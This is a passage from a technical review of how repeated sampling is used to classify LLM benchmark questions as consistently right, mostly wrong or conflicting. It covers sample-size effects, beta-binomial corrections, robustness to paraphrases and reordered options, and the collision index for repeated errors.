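Drawing more samples wouldn't solve this, because it makes smaller leads significant. At 1,000 samples a split of 53 to 47 is labeled consistent, and at 10,000 so is 51 to 49. Two answers are both modes only if they are exactly tied, so with unlimited samples almost no question would be labeled conflicting. A rule with a margin would avoid this. For example, it could count two answers as competing unless the leader has more than 70% of their combined samples. If the leader has 60 out of 100, the 95% confidence interval for its share runs from 0.50 to 0.69, so the answers compete under that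 rule, and more samples would make the label more certain.

Xiao and colleagues chose 100 samples because, in a trial with one model on Hemonc, the labels had stopped changing much by then. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) uses 30 samples because its estimates levelled off at about 20 in the same kind of check. But a stable label can still be wrong. The 50/30/20 question above would typically stay labelled "absent" until about 65 samples.

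An overall agreement rate can also hide the questions that need more samples. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) studied whether a Llama model refuses harmful requests, and found that a single sample matched the majority of 20 for 92.5% of prompts. The single samples came from the same 20, which inflates the figure. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) studied models that judge other models' answers. On the 15 questions where the judge changed its verdict most often, a majority vote needed 15 trials to match the 50-trial verdict 90% of the time.

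The paraphrases add a further complication. If the 100 samples divide evenly, each wording gets five, and answers to the same wording may resemble each other more than answers to different wordings. The tests treat all 100 as independent. Bay and Yearick give the standard correction from survey statistics, in which n samples in groups of m, with correlation ρ inside each group, carry as much information as

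n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If ρ were 0.2, KScope's 100 samples would be worth about 56, too few for a 60/40 split to pass step 4.

### Why small samples distort the category totals

Mislabelled questions don't cancel out when a tester adds up each category. Imagine a benchmark whose true solve rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The share of questions with n right answers in n samples is the average of pⁿ over all these rates:

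∫₀¹ pⁿ dp = 1/(n + 1)

With the same model and questions, the share of questions answered correctly in every sample is 17% for 5 samples, 9% for 10 and 2% for 50. The share with a true solve rate above 0.95 is 5%. Five samples overstate this share more than threefold because many questions with middling solve rates get five right answers by chance. Only 26% of the questions with five right answers in five have a true solve rate above 0.95. Fifty samples understate the share because one wrong answer is enough to exclude a question with a solve rate of 0.97.

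The "never right" category shrinks in the same way with more samples. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) notes that with n samples, any solve rate below 1/n will probably be measured as zero, and therefore uses at least 16,384 samples per problem. Bay and Yearick analysed logs with 10,000 samples per problem, in which Llama 3 8B had an average solve rate of 0.27 on MATH, a set of competition problems. Only about 2% of the problems had no right answer in any of the 10,000 samples. A Beta distribution with the mean and spread they report implies that about 50% of the problems would have had none in 5 samples, 41% in 10 and 21% in 100.

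*Beyond the Mean* (2026) reports that a Llama 3 model was wrong on every run for 906 of 2,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The paper's 80,000 trials over four models work out to ten runs per question for each model. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, and a model guessing at random among ten options would be wrong on all ten runs 35% of the time. The 906 questions probably include many that the model would sometimes get right if it were run more times.

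### Estimating the true shares

A hierarchical model corrects for this by estimating how the true solve rates vary across the whole benchmark. In the beta-binomial version, each question's solve rate comes from a Beta(α, β) distribution, and its number of right answers is then a binomial draw at that rate. The probability of s right answers in n samples is

P(s) = C(n, s) × B(s + α, n − s + β) / B(α, β)

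where B is the beta function, a standard integral. The tester finds the α and β that make the observed counts most probable, then reads off the fitted curve what share of questions lies above or below any cut-off.

*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) shows why the fit should use the raw counts. An earlier method computed each question's observed solve rate, sorted the rates into bins of unequal width and fitted a curve to the bins. When the researchers tried it on 10,000 simulated questions with evenly spread solve rates, it placed too many near zero. The beta-binomial fit came much closer to the true spread. The researchers also used logs of 10,000 samples per problem to test predictions of real models' chances of at least one success in up to 1,000 attempts, and the beta-binomial fit was more accurate than the older methods.

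The method allows a different number of samples for each question, so Kazdan and colleagues draw each new sample from the question with the fewest successes so far. This helps distinguish questions where the model rarely succeeds from those where it never does.

The fitted curve also improves the estimate for a single question. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) fits one Beta distribution to 57 problems and then updates it with each problem's own results. After s right answers in n samples, the problem's solve rate follows Beta(α + s, β + n − s), with a mean of

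(α + s) / (α + β + n)

This pulls extreme results towards the benchmark's average, but less strongly as n grows. In the evenly spread benchmark, where α and β are both 1, five correct answers in five samples give an estimate of 6/7, or about 0.86, instead of 1.

Sorting questions by these estimates and counting them can give the wrong totals. With five samples, no estimate in that benchmark can exceed 0.86, so the count above 0.95 would be zero even though 5% of the questions are truly above it. Adding up each question's probability of being above 0.95 gives the right total.

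Several papers from 2026 use models of this kind. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) fits a beta-binomial to ten samples per question, at six limits on response length. It warns against putting the average solve rate into a formula for repeated attempts. In the benchmark with evenly spread solve rates, the average of 0.5 would give a 97% chance of at least one success in five attempts, but the true figure is 83%.

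*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, uses a hierarchical model to end an evaluation once its estimates are precise enough. For right-or-wrong scores, it replaces the Beta distribution with a bell curve on the log-odds of success, which is more reliable to compute. When the estimated success rate falls below 1%, the software treats its interval as five times wider than it is, so that it doesn't stop before a rare success appears. In nine tests of 200 questions, with ten samples planned per question, early stopping removed 57% to 97% of the samples and changed the average score by at most 0.022.

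Those savings apply to the average score. Bay and Yearick calculate that about two samples per question are enough to estimate it, after which a tester gains more by adding questions. Classifying individual questions takes many more samples. For a question with a solve rate near 0.5, narrowing the interval to a width of 0.05 at Pilditch's 97% level would take about 1,900.

Kazdan and colleagues note that a hierarchical model's prediction can stay wrong however many samples the tester draws if it assumes a Beta curve and the benchmark's real solve rates don't follow one. For example, the curve for the MATH problems implies that 5.5% would remain unsolved after 10,000 samples, but about 2% did in the logs. The assumed curve matters most when there are few samples per question. Five samples per question can be enough to estimate the mean, the spread and three further features of the distribution,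 but the estimated share of questions with solve rates above 0.95 still depends partly on the curve.

A beta-binomial also covers only right and wrong answers. It can adjust the estimated shares of consistently correct and mostly incorrect questions, but it can't distinguish one repeated wrong answer from several different ones. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) allows more than two outcomes by using a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta to several categories. With a separate category for each common answer, the same method could estimate how often a question's samples split mainly between two answers.

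Correcting the shares is harder without an answer key. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) tries to infer a model's error rate from its repeated judgements alone, then checks the result against human labels. A plain binomial model, which treats repeated judgements of an item as independent evidence, underestimated the error rate in all 42 settings, typically by 31 percentage points. It did so because it counted repeated mistakes as correct judgements. A beta-binomial model, which allows the judgements to be correlated, was typically off by 13 points and still underestimated the error rate in 26 settings.

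## Consistently correct answers and whether they survive rewording

If a model answers a question correctly in 20 samples out of 20, its true solve rate on that prompt is very probably above 0.86. But every sample used the same instructions, wording and order of options, so the run shows only that the model reliably gives this answer to this exact text at this temperature. People usually want to conclude something broader, for example that the model knows a medical fact or can simplify fractions.

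### From repeated success to knowledge

The step from a run of correct answers to "the model knows this" relies on four premises:

1. The run wasn't luck, so the true solve rate on this prompt is high.
2. The answer key is right.
3. The model would also be right if the tester asked the same question differently.
4. Whatever produces the answer would also work on closely related questions.

Drawing more samples supports only the claim that the run of correct answers wasn't luck. Even if the answer key is correct, a model can answer correctly every time for reasons that have little to do with the subject.

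One such reason is a preference for an option letter. Suppose a model answers C whenever it can't solve a four-option question. If the correct answers are spread evenly over the letters, it will get a quarter of those questions right in every sample.

A model may also answer a question correctly every time because it remembers the question. Benchmark questions circulate online, so the model may have seen them in training along with their answers. This matters a lot for a maths problem, because the tester wants to know whether the model can solve problems of that kind. It is less of a concern with plain facts, since remembering that Paris is the capital of France is a way of knowing it.

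A model can also reach the right answer by wrong reasoning. If it simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both 6s, it gets the right answer, 1/4. Crossing out both 2s in 12/24 also gives 1/4, but the right answer is 1/2.

Each of these explanations predicts a different result when the tester changes the prompt:

| Source of the correct answer | New sample | New wording | New option order | New numbers |
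|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for C | Right | Right | Wrong, unless the answer stays at C | Right only if the answer is still C |
| Memory of the item and its letter | Right | Often wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Memory of the item and its answer | Right | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Crossing out digits | Right | Right | Right | Usually wrong |
| A correct method | Right | Right | Right | Right |

*Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) used rewording to test for memorised text. If the models were recalling sentences from training, their answers should have been more consistent on those sentences than on newer ones. It found no difference and took this as evidence against memorisation. However, for all but one model, the answer probabilities barely correlated across paraphrases (below 0.2), so there was little consistency to compare.

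### Ten repetitions of the same prompt

In the IBM Research study *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026) asked open models each question ten times without changing the prompt, to measure how often the models answered consistently. They called a question SURE if the model gave the same letter at least 9 times and UNSURE otherwise. A SURE question counted as right if that letter matched the answer key.

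They describe this as "0.99-consistency", because a model with a 99% chance of giving an answer would almost always pass. But passing doesn't show that the model has a 99% chance of giving that answer, since a model that gives it 80% of the time still passes 38% of the time. With nine right answers out of ten, we can be 95% confident only that the true solve rate is above 0.61.

These are some of the results on MMLU-Redux, a corrected selection of MMLU questions with four options:

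| Model | Temperature | SURE | SURE and right | Right among SURE | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.3 | 79% | 58% | 73% | 64.5% |
| | 0.7 | 62% | 49% | 80% | 63.4% |
| | 1.0 | 50% | 43% | 86% | 61.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct | 0.3 | 96% | 81% | 84% | 82.6% |
| | 0.7 | 91% | 79% | 87% | 82.5% |
| | 1.0 | 87% | 77% | 88% | 82.3% |

Small models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, typically answered 50% to 85% of questions consistently at their best temperature. On MMLU-Redux, the average for small models fell from 69% at temperature 0.3 to 46% at 0.7 and 32% at 1.0. The three models with roughly 50 to 80 billion parameters answered 96% to 99% of questions consistently at their best settings.

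Temperature changed consistency much more than accuracy. Raising it from 0.3 to 1.0 lowered Llama 3 8B Instruct's accuracy by 3 points and its share of consistently correct questions by 15 points, while its accuracy on the SURE questions rose from 73% to 86%. At a higher temperature, the model is less consistent on questions where its top answer is only slightly more probable than the alternatives, so the answers that stay consistent are those it gives the highest probability. On this benchmark, those answers were more often right.

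That pattern mostly disappeared on MedQA, a set of 1,273 five-option questions from the US medical licensing exam. The study's longer preprint, *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, reports that accuracy among the SURE questions usually stayed level or fell as the temperature rose. For Mistral 7B Instruct it fell from 29% to 19%. At temperature 1 this model still answered 43% of the questions consistently, but its accuracy on them was about what it would get by always choosing the same letter. A preference for certain letters could explain this, although the paper doesn't report which letters the model chose.

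Repeating a question also can't rule out that the model memorised the answer. Pinhanez and colleagues warn that larger models are more likely to have seen the benchmark in training, which could account for part of their high consistency. They included IBM's Granite models because the developers had tried to keep benchmarks out of the training data, and the Granite models behaved much like the other small models. The study had no similar check for the larger models.

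The study also could not detect wrong reasoning. The prompt asked for the letter first and then an explanation, but most runs stopped after three tokens, before the model could explain anything.

### Changing the instructions and the order of options

A model can be very consistent on one prompt and much less so across several. *SCORE*, a robustness test from NVIDIA (Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina, 2025), asked nine open models the same questions in three ways: with five random samples from a fixed prompt at temperature 0.7, with ten different sets of instructions, and with the correct option moved through every position. It measured consistency as the share of answer pairs that match. If nine out of ten answers agree, 36 of the 45 pairs match, so consistency is 80%.

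On MMLU-Pro, five of the models had these consistency rates:

| Model | Random samples | Option orders | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 92.5% | 65.9% | 49.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.4% | 59.6% | 47.9% |
| Qwen2 72B | 86.9% | 76.2% | 72.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.8% | 76.6% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 83.3% | 83.1% | 79.8% |

All nine models were least consistent when the instructions changed. For example, when asked who was on the $500 bill, Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered William McKinley with one set of instructions but answered Benjamin Franklin with another. Qwen2 7B was the most consistent model under repeated sampling, but fewer than half of its answer pairs matched when the instructions differed.

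Some of these instructions asked for step-by-step reasoning and others didn't, so they changed how the model worked through the question as well as the wording of the request. The runs with new instructions or option orders also appear to have used greedy decoding, which would explain why Llama 3.1 8B was more consistent across option orders than across random samples.

Moving the correct option also revealed strong position preferences. On AGIEval, a collection of standardised exam questions, Mistral Nemo 12B's accuracy ranged from 35.9% to 65.1% depending on where the correct answer was. If the correct answers are often in the position such a model prefers, repeated sampling will make it look more knowledgeable than it is.

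### Rewording the question itself

Rewording a question tests whether a model can still answer it when the phrasing changes. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025), models answered six versions of each four-option question, the original and five paraphrases. On average, they chose the same option for all six versions on 70% to 85% of the questions.

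The overall score can hide these changes. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on open-ended questions with greedy decoding. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Qwen3 1.7B scored 16.9% both on the original wordings and by majority vote over all wordings. Yet the original wording and the majority vote led to different grades (correct, incorrect or not attempted) on 23% of the questions, and the gains and losses in correct answers cancelled out.

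Some of this variation could be ordinary randomness. To separate randomness from the effect of wording, the same group ran a controlled comparison in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). Four models answered seven wordings of each question, five times per wording, at temperature 0.7. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, two answers to different wordings differed in correctness more often than two answers to the same wording. For Qwen3 8B on TruthfulQA, the rates were 17.2% and 6.6%. In the exception, the model got only about 1% of the questions right.

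Repeating one wording therefore overstates reliability. Suppose a model's solve rate is 1.0 on half of a question's possible wordings and 0.6 on the other half. If a tester picks one wording at random and samples it five times, the chance of five right answers is

(1⁵ + 0.6⁵)/2 ≈ 54%

If the tester draws a new wording for each sample, the chance of five right answers is 0.8⁵ ≈ 33%, although the average solve rate is still 0.8. In the experiment, spreading five attempts over five wordings lowered the share of questions with five right answers by 0.5 to 11.3 percentage points. It also raised the share with at least one right answer by 1.1 to 9.7 points, so a model can answer some questions in a new wording that it fails in the original.

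Faulty paraphrases may explain part of the drop. Human annotators agreed with the automatic paraphrase check on 97% to 98% of pairs. If 2% of accepted paraphrases changed the question, about 15% of sets of eight would contain at least one faulty paraphrase. A changed question may still have the same answer, so the effect on the scores is probably smaller than that.

Longer reasoning doesn't always help. In a separate comparison, the researchers turned on the thinking mode of six Qwen3 models. On GSM8K, the share of questions answered correctly in every wording rose by more than accuracy did for all six. On MMLU, the largest model's accuracy fell by 7.1 points, and its share of questions answered correctly in every wording fell by 23.2 points. Most of the models in these experiments are small or old, so the results are weak evidence of how often the strongest models of late 2026 fail after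 a rewording.

### Families of related tasks

A memorised answer or a flawed method can survive any rewording, so a tester also has to change the problem. In *The “Question Neighbourhood” Approach for Systematic Evaluation of Code-Generating LLMs*, Honarvar, Rei and Donaldson test models on families of programming tasks that differ only in a few values. One task is to write a function that adds up the even numbers between two positions in a list, and its variants use different positions.

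The researchers, from Imperial College London, wrote 60 such templates from scratch so that models couldn't have memorised them, and made 100 variants of each. They gave every variant to 22 models five times at each of two temperatures, and ran the resulting code against automatic tests. Each family gets three scores:

- **Accuracy** is the share of all answers that are correct.
- **Correctness potential** is the share of variants with at least one correct answer in five.
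- **Consistent correctness** is the share of variants with five correct answers in five.

Suppose a model answers each of the 100 variants five times, and solves 60 of them every time, 20 of them three times and the other 20 never. Its accuracy is (300 + 60)/500 = 0.72, its correctness potential is 0.80 and its consistent correctness is 0.60.

At temperature 0, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4 and GPT-4o had median consistent-correctness scores of 0.98 to 0.99 across the 60 families. But each model had unusually low scores on 12 to 14 families. A tester who tried only one variant from such a family might have seen five correct answers and concluded that the model could do the task in general.

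Some variants are harder than others. One asks for all the elements between positions 0 and 1, excluding both ends, so the correct result is an empty list. A model that fails this variant may still handle ordinary cases well. Honarvar and colleagues include such cases because a programmer who understands the instruction should be able to handle them too. The wording within a family stays the same apart from the values, so these tests complement rewording but don't replace it.

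### What a test has to vary

To claim that a model knows a fact, a tester should reword the question and, if it is multiple-choice, put the correct option in every position. To claim that the model has mastered a method, the tester should also try new numbers or cases, preferably written after the model's training ended. In both cases, the tester should sample each version more than once, because a single wrong answer could result from either the change or random sampling.

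Ten right answers to one wording of a question give a lower bound on the model's solve rate for that wording only. To get the same bound on the model's chance of answering another random wording correctly, the tester needs ten right answers to ten randomly drawn wordings, one for each wording.

Even this bound applies only to wordings like those tested. Faghih and colleagues point out that their generated paraphrases aren't a random sample of what real users type.

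## Mostly incorrect answers, repeated or scattered

The label "mostly incorrect" covers both repeated and scattered mistakes, and the solve rate can be the same for both.

### The collision index

A tester can tell the patterns apart with the *collision index*, the chance that two wrong samples on the same question, picked at random, give the same answer. If n samples are wrong and nₐ of them give the wrong answer a, the index is

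C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, uses this index to study how reasoning changes a model's mistakes ("self-consistency" is another name for taking a majority vote over samples). Suppose a model gets 4 of 20 samples right on each of two questions:

| | Repeated mistake | Scattered mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Right samples | 4 | 4 |
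| Wrong samples | 14 give one answer, 2 give others | 2 for each of eight answers |
| Solve rate | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Collision index | (14 × 13)/(16 × 15) = 0.76 | (8 × 2 × 1)/(16 × 15) = 0.07 |
| Majority vote | Wrong | Right |

Only a fifth of the samples for the scattered question are correct, but the majority vote is still correct because no wrong answer appears more than twice.

For Orgad and colleagues' two questions, the index is 1 on the question about the Welsh town, where every wrong sample gave the same answer, and at most 0.09 on the question of who wrote *The Kill List*.

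The index needs at least two wrong samples, and with exactly two it can only be 0 or 1. Its value also depends on the answer format. If a model picked among the wrong options at random, the index would average 1/3 on a four-option question and 1/9 on a ten-option one. In free text it would be close to 0. Bao and Redish's G also uses only the wrong answers, but its formula needs a fixed list of options, so it doesn't work for free text.

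### Repeated mistakes in larger models

Tan and colleagues counted a wrong answer as a self-consistent error only if the model's greedy answer and 15 random samples at temperature 0.5 all meant the same thing. If even one sample differed, the question went into the "inconsistent" group, which therefore mixes scattered answers with nearly unanimous ones.

They counted both kinds of error in nine Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, using general-knowledge questions and SciQ, a set of science questions. Inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew. The number of self-consistent errors stayed about level or rose slightly, so they made up a growing share of all errors. Larger models may still make self-consistent errors on different questions than smaller ones, because they may correct some of the smaller models' errors and repeat one wrong answer to questions where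 the smaller models' answers varied.

The researchers then tested whether existing methods could detect the two kinds of error. They scored each method by AUROC, the chance that it rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ:

| Detection method | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
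|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Average probability of the answer's tokens | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| The model's own true-or-false verdict | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal activity | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| The same, plus a classifier on a second model's activity | 0.87 | 0.94 |

Semantic entropy is the entropy of the answer distribution after grouping answers with the same meaning. Across the four models and two datasets compared, it scored between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors and between 0.82 and 0.92 on inconsistent ones.

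Semantic entropy fails almost by definition, because it measures whether samples agree, and Tan and colleagues selected errors on which all the samples agreed. It will be near zero on these errors, just as it is when the model is consistently correct. It is more informative that the other methods also did worse, since none of them compares samples. Even a classifier with access to the model's internal activity did worse on the repeated mistakes, which suggests that they resemble correct answers inside the model too.

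### Agreement above 80% on wrong answers

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyses the largest set of repeated samples, 265,000 from three versions of OpenAI's gpt-4.1. The samples were drawn by 53 participants in a graduate computer science course, who each wrote their own prompts and sampled each assigned question 50 times at temperature 1. The questions came from AIME and from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each.

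One participant's 50 samples on one question make up an entry. The results on GPQA were:

| Model | Entries with agreement of 0.8 or more | Modal answer wrong in those entries | Modal answer wrong in all entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-nano | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 62% | 36% | 48% |
| gpt-4.1-mini, told to reason step by step | 59% | 28% | 42% |
| gpt-4.1 | 77% | 48% | 52% |

The full gpt-4.1 had the highest agreement among its repeated answers, but its high agreement was the least informative about correctness. Keeping only the entries with agreement of at least 0.8 lowered its error rate from 52% to 48%. The same filter lowered the error rate of the mini version with step-by-step reasoning from 42% to 28%.

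Nobody recorded which exact version of each model the participants used, so Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with fixed versions and one prompt. The full model again had higher agreement than the mini model (0.89 versus 0.82), and both got 48% of the questions right by majority vote.

Because several participants often sampled the same question, Ding could also check whether the mistakes recurred under other people's prompts. He called an entry confidently wrong if agreement was at least 0.8 and the solve rate at most 0.3. For gpt-4.1, 50% of the GPQA questions were confidently wrong for at least one participant, and 28% were for every participant who tried them. More than half of the questions that were confidently wrong for one participant were therefore confidently wrong for all of them. That share is probably too high, since an average of only 2.5 people sampled each question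 under each condition, and a confidently wrong question with only one participant automatically counts as wrong for all. The participants may also have shared code.

On AIME, where the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, the same model's average agreement was only 0.46, and its majority vote was right 17% of the time. Often, no single wrong answer was consistently the most common.

The gpt-4.1 models date from April 2025 and don't reason before answering unless prompted to, and Tan and colleagues' models are older still. Ding also tested three newer Claude models on 48 GPQA questions, with ten samples each and no control over the temperature. Claude Opus 4.7 reached an agreement of 0.8 on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. The exact rates will differ for the strongest models of late 2026, which make fewer mistakes on such questions.

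### The same weights with reasoning on and off

Reasoning models usually also differ from other models in size and training, so a simple comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning. Althoubi avoided this problem by using Qwen3, which lets users turn reasoning on or off without changing the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). He ran the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions in both modes on five benchmarks, with eight samples per problem at temperature 0.6.

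AMC is another American maths competition. The first two columns of figures show the collision index, and the last two show the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right. Each cell gives the value with reasoning off, then with it on.

| Benchmark | Collision index, 8B | Collision index, 32B | Mostly incorrect, 8B | Mostly incorrect, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 → 0.51 | 0.30 → 0.49 | 11% → 3% | 12% → 3% |
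| AIME | 0.14 → 0.26 | 0.10 → 0.19 | 80% → 17% | 79% → 14% |
| AMC | 0.22 → 0.25 | 0.16 → 0.59 | 30% → 6% | 31% → 5% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.65 → 0.77 | 0.61 → 0.74 | 47% → 34% | 39% → 27% |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 → 0.75 | 0.59 → 0.77 | 21% → 15% | 19% → 11% |

In all ten comparisons, wrong answers matched each other more often when the models used reasoning. If reasoning made no difference and the comparisons were independent, the chance of this would be 1 in 2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. The comparisons aren't fully independent, because both models answered the same problems. Individually, only six of the ten differences are clearly above zero.

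A different mix of problems could also raise the index. With reasoning on, the model fails fewer problems, and the ones it still fails may be those where it is especially prone to one particular wrong answer. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on problems that had at least two wrong samples in both modes. Nine of the ten pairs had enough such problems, and the index rose in all nine.

The average share of mostly incorrect problems fell from 36.9% to 13.6%, a factor of 2.7. Most of the drop came from the maths competitions. On GPQA and MMLU-Pro, the share fell by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.6.

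The number of repeated mistakes left depends on both effects. On GPQA, the 8B model gave at least two wrong answers on 135 problems without reasoning and on 100 with it. Multiplying each count by the collision index gives the number of these problems on which two random wrong answers would match. With reasoning, that number fell only from about 88 to 77, while the number on which they would differ fell from about 47 to 23. Reasoning therefore removed about half of the scattered mistakes but only an eighth of the repeated ones, much as Tan and colleagues found for model size. On MATH-500, however, the matching cases also fell sharply, from about 44 to 13.

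When wrong answers are concentrated on fewer alternatives, a majority vote should also be less likely to pick a right answer that only a few samples give. Althoubi looked at problems where one to three of the eight samples were right. For the 8B model, the majority vote was right on 13.0% of these problems without reasoning and 6.7% with it, but there were too few problems to be sure of the difference.

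### Does agreement show that the answer is right?

The common argument that an answer is probably right if the samples agree depends on several premises, some much better supported than others.

The agreement between samples must be more than luck, which is easy to establish. If all 15 samples give the same answer, the model's true rate of giving it is above 0.82 with 95% confidence, so further samples at the same settings would mostly agree too.

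It also treats each sample as independent evidence about the truth. But the samples all come from the same weights and prompt, so anything in these that favours a wrong answer favours it in every sample. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, measured the correlation between errors on five maths and science benchmarks and found it was 0.68 between samples from one model and 0.47 between models from different families. Fifteen samples from one model therefore provide much less evidence than fifteen independent opinions would.

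A model can choose the same answer almost every time even when it has almost nothing to base that answer on. This contradicts a further premise, that a model without the answer would guess and its guesses would vary. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) took nine random three-option questions from a reading-comprehension test and removed the passages they were about. He then gave each question to GPT-4o 1,200 times, with the options in random order. On three of the nine, the model chose the same wrong option more than 99% of the time. When Bradley also removed the questions and left only the options, the model still had strong favourites, though not always the same ones as before.

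The conclusion could still hold probabilistically if agreement were much more common on right answers than on wrong ones. In Ding's figures for gpt-4.1 on GPQA, 77% of entries had high agreement, and 52% of these were right, compared with 48% of all entries. High agreement therefore occurred in 0.77 × 0.52/0.48 = 83% of the entries with a right modal answer and in 0.77 × 0.48/0.52 = 71% of those with a wrong one. These rates are so close that high agreement hardly helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones. For the mini version with step-by-step reasoning, the rates are 73% and 39%, so high agreement does help there.

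On questions that a model usually gets right, a unanimous answer is usually right too because of the base rate, whether or not the agreement adds any information. If a model is right on 90% of questions and agreement separates right answers from wrong ones as poorly as it did for gpt-4.1, a unanimous answer is right about 91% of the time. This may be why the argument seems to work in everyday use, where most questions are easy for the model, even though it fails on hard questions, where people most want a check.

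A model with higher agreement isn't necessarily more reliable than another model either. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) tested how often models repeat known medical mistakes when the clinical situation appears in different forms. Among models with similar scores on medical benchmarks, those that applied medical concepts more consistently across related prompts also repeated the known mistakes more often. Within one model, however, consistency on a particular concept didn't predict mistakes about it.

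### Why a model repeats a mistake

Tan and colleagues do not establish what causes the repeated mistakes. They suggest that the training data may contain common misconceptions, or that later training may introduce a bias. The mistakes could also come from a preference for options in certain positions, or from a shortcut that leads to the wrong answer whenever the model uses it.

If position causes the mistake, the model should keep choosing the same letter when the options are reordered. Ding tested this on 48 GPQA questions, using the original order and two random orders, with 50 samples for each. The modal answer had the same content in all three orders on only 35% of the questions for gpt-4.1-mini and 56% for gpt-4.1. Both models chose D about 15% of the time, whichever option was listed there, although D was correct for a quarter of the questions in the original order.

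Majority accuracy also fell after the shuffle, from 50% to 29% for the mini version and from 46% to 39% for gpt-4.1. A fixed bias against D doesn't obviously explain that drop, because the correct answers were spread evenly across the letters before the shuffle. With 48 questions, the drop could be partly due to chance.

Other evidence suggests that position matters less. In Bradley's experiment, the options were shuffled at random, so a repeated mistake had to follow the content of the option. The model's choices were also spread far more evenly across positions than across answers. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found a preference for certain letters in data from 24 models, but this was largely due to one very small model, Llama 3.2 1B. Althoubi's maths problems had no options, yet reasoning still made the wrong answers coincide more often. Position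 probably accounts for some repeated mistakes on multiple-choice tests, more in small models than in large ones.

In a much-studied example of the tempting shortcut, a user wants to wash their car, the car wash is 100 metres away, and the user asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, although the car has to be there. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) found that about 70% of the failed answers treated the question as purely about distance. About another 10% mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash but still recommended walking. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) attributes the mistake to the explicit number, which leads models to base their answers on distance rather than the unstated requirement.

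A shortcut of this kind should disappear when a different prompt leads the model to consider the overlooked fact. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the question 20 times under each of three prompts, all containing a set of structured reasoning instructions. With the instructions alone, the model was right 20 times out of 20, and 100 out of 100 in a repeat. When they were part of a longer prompt of the kind used in commercial products, it was right 0 times out of 20 with one version and 6 out of 20 with another. The model had the knowledge it needed even when it was wrong every time, so a repeated mistake doesn't prove that knowledge is missing.

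Shortcuts may also explain why reasoning doesn't remove more of these mistakes. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) argues that on the car-wash question, the model's answer is often fixed before it reasons, and the reasoning only justifies that answer. If so, longer reasoning would produce a better defence of the same answer. The evidence from inside the model is preliminary, and one trick question can't show how common this is.

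If a model has a misconception, it should give the same wrong answer when the options are reordered or the prompt is improved, and other models trained on similar text should give that answer too. Liu looked for such cases on GPQA with four models from different developers: Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. On 6 of the 198 questions, all four gave the same answer and it was marked wrong. In two of the six, the answer was right but the grading program had misread its format.

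The other four look more like a shared habit than a false belief. In one, the models gave an energy as 1,900 kJ per mole, while the key gives the same quantity as 11.44 kJ per gram. In another, all four models calculated that a particle makes 2,500 revolutions in an accelerator, while the key has 3,536. These numbers differ by a factor of √2, so the mistake probably comes from one shared assumption about how to set up the problem. In the third, the models left out the same details of a molecule's three-dimensional structure, and in the fourth, they linked a spectral line to the source most often associated with it.

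The shortcut explanation therefore has the best experimental support, though only on one question. Misconceptions are harder to confirm. The usual evidence is that several models make the same mistake, but this would also happen if the models used the same shortcut or if the answer key was wrong.

### Whether different models repeat the same mistakes

If repeated mistakes came mainly from widely shared text, different models should often make the same ones. The evidence seems to conflict. Tan and colleagues report that these errors rarely overlap. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Ding, however, compared gpt-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions and found that when gpt-4.1 and a Claude model were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 50% to 71% of the time. The rate expected by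 chance, allowing for each model's tendency to pick certain letters, was 27% to 38%. The excess was statistically significant for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 but not for Opus 4.7, where both models were wrong on only 12 questions.

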